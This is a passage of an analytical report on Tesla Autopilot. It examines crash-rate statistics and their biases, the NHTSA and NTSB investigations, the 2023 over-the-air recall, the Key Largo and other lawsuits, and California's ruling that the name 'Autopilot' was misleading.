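| Exact | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| One some time before, one some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only one some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| None | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
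| All, including 135 other cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

NHTSA divided the totals in the last row:

before: 86 / 64.8 = 1.33 crashes per million miles

after: 192 / 235.9 = 0.81 crashes per million miles

This gives a 39% reduction. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes happened in cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. Leaving out those 18 lowers the first rate to 1.05 and the reduction to 22%.

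For the 8,881 cars with two readings, the change in crash rate depends on when the missing miles were driven. The cars covered about 59 million miles between the readings, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted before installation. If all those miles came after Autosteer was installed, the group's crash rate fell by 77%, but if they all came before, it rose by about 60%.

For the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21. This doesn't show that Autosteer made crashes more common, because these cars were only 13% of the total, and some of the worst crashes from the earlier period may be missing, since a car wrecked before Autosteer came out could never receive it. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found, oddly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, and it declined to vouch for the data. The company showed that NHTSA's figure was unsound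 but did not establish the correct figure.

Some of the early miles in NHTSA's data came before Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warning, so these features could explain part of any fall in crashes. NHTSA also had no comparison group of Teslas whose owners never bought Autopilot.

NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest", according to Claims Journal (2019). Tesla objected that the analysis covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had driven on Autopilot by then. This is a reasonable point about newer software, but it doesn't make the 40% figure more reliable. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said people had taken the original figure too seriously, calling it a "back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency.

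In a separate HLDI study of Tesla insurance claims, cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer claims for damage to the Tesla itself, but no significant change in claims for damage to others' property or for injuries. This result is hard to interpret, because a system that prevents rear-end crashes should also reduce claims for damage to other cars.

### Miles per crash

In 2018 Tesla began publishing its own crash figures every quarter. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash for every 2.9 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.6 million miles without it, according to Claims Journal. By these figures, the crash rate was about 45% lower with Autopilot.

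A comparison like this can show a large benefit where none exists. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on other roads, whether Autopilot is on or off. Drivers cover 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, but only 40% of their other miles:

with Autopilot: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles

without: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 crashes per million miles

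With the assumed crash rates, Autopilot would appear to reduce crashes by 45% even if it had no effect. Those rates are realistic, because in 2021 American interstates carried 26% of the traffic but had only 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate per mile was about three times as high on other roads.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tried to remove this bias from Tesla's reports for July 2018 to March 2021. He took the mix of roads from the MIT study by Fridman and colleagues, in which drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of their other miles. He estimated from recordings of 3,500 ordinary American drivers that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off motorways as on them.

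With these figures, Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. The result varied a lot from quarter to quarter. Teslas on Autopilot crashed 9% more often than those without it at the end of 2019, and 32% less often in the next quarter.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. The table shows the results with other values in its place, keeping Goodall's mix of roads and the average advantage of 43%.

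| Crash rate off motorways, compared with on them | Apparent reduction if Autopilot has no effect | What is left of Tesla's 43% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 43% fewer crashes |
| 2.0 times as high (Goodall) | 37% | 9% fewer crashes |
| 2.3 times as high | 43% | No difference |
| 3.2 times as high (US interstates, 2021) | 54% | 24% more crashes |

It isn't clear which row is right, because Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, while Goodall's ratio comes mostly from milder crashes. In the recordings he used, crashes that set off airbags were about as frequent on motorways as elsewhere. That would leave Tesla's advantage unchanged, but there were only about nine such crashes, far too few to rely on.

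Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo used police reports from four states to calculate separate crash rates for motorways and ordinary streets. Rates like these would be a better benchmark for Tesla's cars if Tesla also published its mileage by type of road.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and fewer than 1% are under 25, an age group that crashes about twice as often as average. Adjusting the crash rates of Tesla drivers to match the ages of American drivers in general raised them by about 11%. This adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars but is of little use in judging Autopilot, because the same owners drive with and without it.

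Even on the same motorway, drivers tend to use Autopilot for the easier parts. They often switch it off to change lanes or leave the motorway, when crashes are more likely, and may use it less in bad weather. A remaining advantage of 10% could come entirely from such differences. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment, but this doesn't correct for the easier driving.

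Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's method to later Tesla data and got a more favourable result. They found that the crash rate with Autopilot was significantly lower than the estimated motorway rate without it, and that the gap grew over time. They also noted that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed showed fewer crashes.

This deserves some weight, but less than it seems to. A significance test accounts for chance variation between quarters, but not for a wrong ratio between types of road. Tesla had also changed the data. Until March 2021 it had separated driving without Autopilot by whether active safety features were on, but in January 2022 it revised its past reports to show only driving with and without Autopilot (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*). Lennox and colleagues also count HLDI's BMW study among the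 significant results in favour of partial automation, although Driving Assistant Plus added nothing in that study to the effect of AEB and adaptive cruise control.

### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Its cars report crashes over the mobile network, so a report may fail if the signal is poor or the crash breaks the antenna. Tesla usually receives data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. The agency also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

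Missed crashes bias the comparison only if the system misses a different share of crashes with Autopilot than without it. This could happen because crashes at high speed or in remote areas may be harder to detect, and Autopilot may be on in more of them. If the true crash rates are equal, but Tesla misses 30% of crashes with Autopilot and 10% of those without it, Autopilot will appear to prevent 22% of crashes.

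The 18% figure also means that Tesla's airbag crashes can't be compared directly with the national rate of crashes reported to police. If Teslas crashed exactly as often as other cars, that comparison would make them appear to crash less than a fifth as often.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, under a Standing General Order. These reports can't show which system is safest, partly because Tesla learns of many crashes automatically while most other makers rely mainly on customers' claims. Streetsblog's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) also notes that the counts don't account for how many cars each maker had on the road or how far people drove them.

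A fairer test would compare the same cars on the same roads with the system on and off. Leslie and colleagues (2022) attempted this for Super Cruise, using General Motors' records of where drivers used it. They found no significant difference, but they had only eight relevant crashes, too few to make finding one likely. If drivers use a system for 40% of their miles and it has no effect, about three of eight crashes should happen while it is on. Even a count of one would not be convincing, because one or none would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

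## Who was held responsible, and what was changed?

A driver who has to supervise a car is normally held responsible for a crash, even if the car was steering itself. In December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. The driver pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

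Carmakers rely on the same rule. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" whenever Autosteer is on, and must keep both hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

Under American product law, a carmaker can be liable for a dangerous design or a poor warning even when the driver was also at fault, especially if it could have foreseen the driver's behaviour and made it less likely at a reasonable cost. In 1975, a US appeals court considered a case about General Motors pickups whose wheels had broken. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, but the court held that a safety defect can include failures caused by abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

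Inattention is the foreseeable misuse of partial automation. Psychologists had predicted it decades earlier, and by 2017 Cadillac was selling a car with a camera that checked for it. The argument against holding makers responsible is that people can misuse any driver aid. If makers have to pay when drivers ignore clear warnings, careless drivers have less reason to be careful, and makers may hold back useful equipment.

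### From no defect to foreseeable misuse

The US safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its first Autopilot inquiry after the fatal crash at Williston, Florida. It closed the inquiry in January 2017, having found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. It also calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds, according to BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*.

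NHTSA closed its Tesla case without identifying a "safety-related defect trend" and saw no need to look further at that time, but it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The agency also noted that manufacturers must consider how drivers might misuse a system. That principle would later count against Tesla, but NHTSA didn't yet think the evidence called for action.

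The campaign group Consumer Watchdog called the agency "too cozy with the industry". It argued that the problem was Tesla's publicity, including videos of its chief executive, Elon Musk, with his hands off the wheel. A review of whether the equipment worked as designed would not have resolved that complaint.

By June 2022 NHTSA had far more crashes to examine. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) moved a second investigation to a more serious stage and stated that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design or operation made the misuse foreseeable. The agency reasoned that because a Level 2 system depends on its driver, helping the driver to supervise is part of making the system safe.

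NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. In all 11 crashes for which the agency had detailed data, the car had recorded the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of these cars gave no reminder to supervise until the last minute before the crash. The drivers still failed in their duty to watch the road, but it is hard to blame only their misuse of the system when they had passed Tesla's built-in check.

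### What the NTSB asked carmakers to do

The accident investigators at the NTSB had reached a similar view five years earlier. In September 2017 they recommended that BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo build in safeguards that limit partial automation to the conditions it was designed for, and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who isn't.

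By February 2020, five of the six had told the board what they were doing or planned to do, but Tesla had not formally replied. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk to complain that Tesla had still not acted on either recommendation. The board could do little more because it can't make rules.

The other five replied, but in March 2020 none of them was yet using satellite positioning to limit use of their systems to suitable motorways. Most of the systems that IIHS rated in 2024 still had poor safeguards.

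During the investigation of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla explained its rejection of the first recommendation. It told the NTSB that limits on where a system operates don't apply at Level 2, because the driver decides where the system is suitable to use. This is a fair reading of the SAE scale, but it leaves open whether a company should let people use a motorway system on a road with crossing traffic when the company could prevent them.

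### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 5 December Tesla decided to recall the cars, and it filed the papers a week later. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, the oldest from model year 2012.

In its filing, Tesla described the defect as controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of the system. It reported that 100% of the recalled cars had this defect, but also said that it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

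NHTSA and Tesla later described the outcome differently. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and claims that the agency's analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". This overstates their agreement, since Tesla disagreed in its filing. If Tesla had refused to recall the cars, NHTSA could have ordered it to, and Tesla could have challenged the order in court. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, no judge decided whether a weak check on the driver is a safety defect.

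Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The table lists the remedy's five parts, as described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and the limits of each.

| Problem | What the update changed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancelled the steering without noticing | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever; turning the wheel then cancels speed control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers can switch it on or off, even on the move |
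| Drivers used Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| Drivers stopped watching as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive it was |
| Drivers stopped watching during the trip | A week's suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
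| Drivers could miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla tightened the checks on unsuitable roads but did not keep Autopilot off them, so the NTSB's first recommendation from 2017 remained unmet. None of the recall's five parts dealt directly with loss of grip on wet roads, one of the three types of crash that NHTSA had identified. Tesla released an update to reduce those crashes separately from the recall.

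The suspension would mostly affect the drivers with the most lockouts. In the month-long trial by Mueller and colleagues, a suspension after three lockouts would have applied only to the one driver who caused most of them. The other drivers usually touched the wheel just in time and could have kept using the system.

### Was the update enough?

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the update, of the same three types as before the recall. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. Six involved loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering.

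The update didn't end these crashes, but it's hard to tell from the count how many it prevented. In roughly the last year of its earlier review, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall began, it counted 20, or between four and five a month. That would be a large improvement if the two figures were comparable, but many cars received the update weeks or months into the period, and the agency's count was preliminary.

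But when NHTSA's engineers ran their own tests with the cabin camera covered, they could not detect any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This matters especially for older cars, because many Model S and Model X cars built by 2020 have no cabin camera.

The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This objection is reasonable, since the drivers who most need a stricter setting may be the least likely to turn it on. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, said he "struggled to believe" that much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety. Tesla could reply that some people find a sudden slowdown unpleasant or even dangerous in traffic, but NHTSA wanted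 to see Tesla's reasoning and any tests.

To judge the remedy, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, broken down by hardware version. It also asked how many warnings the cars had given and how many owners had turned on the single-pull option. The agency could use these figures to compare crash rates before and after the update, which outside researchers have not been able to do.

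NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made some safety changes outside the recall. It had raised the same issue in October 2021, when it asked Tesla about an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency lights in the dark, and whether the company would file a recall for it. US law requires a recall when a maker determines that its cars have a safety defect. The website Teslarati defended the update as a proactive improvement rather than a response to a defect. This argument has some merit, because a company that had to declare a defect whenever it improved its software might improve it less often. But if a company repairs a dangerous fault without declaring it, the regulator can't easily check the repair and owners may never learn of the fault.

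By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That share is far higher than usual for recalls that require a garage visit, but it includes cars whose owners never turned on the optional part. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list kept by an independent website, still listed RQ24009 as open in April 2026, and there was no public sign of a result by early December.

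NHTSA also investigated companies other than Tesla. According to the same list, it opened a case on collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise on the same day as RQ24009. Ten days earlier, it had begun an engineering analysis of Hondas that braked for no reason, including the 2017 CR-V.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019 a man was driving a 2019 Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

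The driver settled with the victims separately. Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that the company had let Autopilot work on a road it wasn't intended for, had not monitored the driver well enough, and had led him to expect too much of the car. The driver testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

Tesla mainly argued that the driver caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the adaptive cruise control's braking, and he had accepted responsibility from the start. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

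This is a serious argument, because a defect makes a company liable only if it helped cause the harm. A better check would have made no difference if the driver would have reached for the phone in any car. But Tesla's design contributed if he reached for it because he believed the car was monitoring the road, or if the car could have been designed to block Autopilot there. The answer depends largely on what the driver believed, and he described that to the jury.

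On 1 August 2025 the jury, in a federal court in Miami, put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on the driver. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its own share, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million

More than four-fifths of the total is therefore punitive damages. The two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but they disagreed about whether that meant the full $129 million or only Tesla's share. If it meant the full amount, the $200 million was within the limit. Tesla argued that it meant only the company's share, which would have reduced the total to about $170 million.

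Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to uphold the verdict, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. They argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to the driver and that defects led to the crash. In November Tesla urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash, according to a later article by Curley (2026).

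Appeals judges mainly consider whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence and whether the trial judge made a legal mistake, without hearing the witnesses again. Even if they uphold the verdict, it won't establish that Autopilot is defective in every crash, since another jury could weigh another driver's conduct differently.

### Trials that Tesla won

Two Californian juries had already decided in Tesla's favour in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street in 2019 while using Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that its manual warned against using the system on such streets. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had made clear the car didn't drive itself.

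In October a jury in Riverside County considered the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a motorway at 65 mph and hit a tree. The plaintiffs said a fault in the car had made it swerve. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three.

The Lee verdict is of limited use for judging the argument about foreseeable misuse, because a manufacturing defect is a fault in how the car was built, not in how Tesla designed it to supervise its driver. The Hsu case is closer to Key Largo, since both drivers used Autopilot on an unsuitable road. But Hsu was suing over her own use of a system whose warnings she could have read. Benavides and Angulo were standing by the road and had never agreed to any warning, so a jury may feel differently about them.

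Trials are also a poor sample of disputes, because some disputes settle before trial. Tesla settled with the family of the Mountain View driver in April 2024, just before a jury was due to hear the case, so no court decided how much his phone game and the car's steering error each contributed to the crash.

### The name "Autopilot"

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV had to show only that the names broke the state's advertising rules, not that they had caused a crash.

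Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the company's warnings told customers to supervise the car. The warnings are a weaker defense than they seem, because people often come across the name before they read any warning. Both the IIHS survey and NHTSA's review suggested that the name could lead drivers to trust the car too much.

In 2022 California also passed a law that in effect barred Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, Land Line reported. Experts and regulators had called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to sell* (2026).

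In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the word "Autopilot" was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to correct its marketing first. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word to market its cars in California, and dropped the suspension. By then, most buyers of Teslas built up to 2020 had been driving with Autopilot, under that name, for more than five years.
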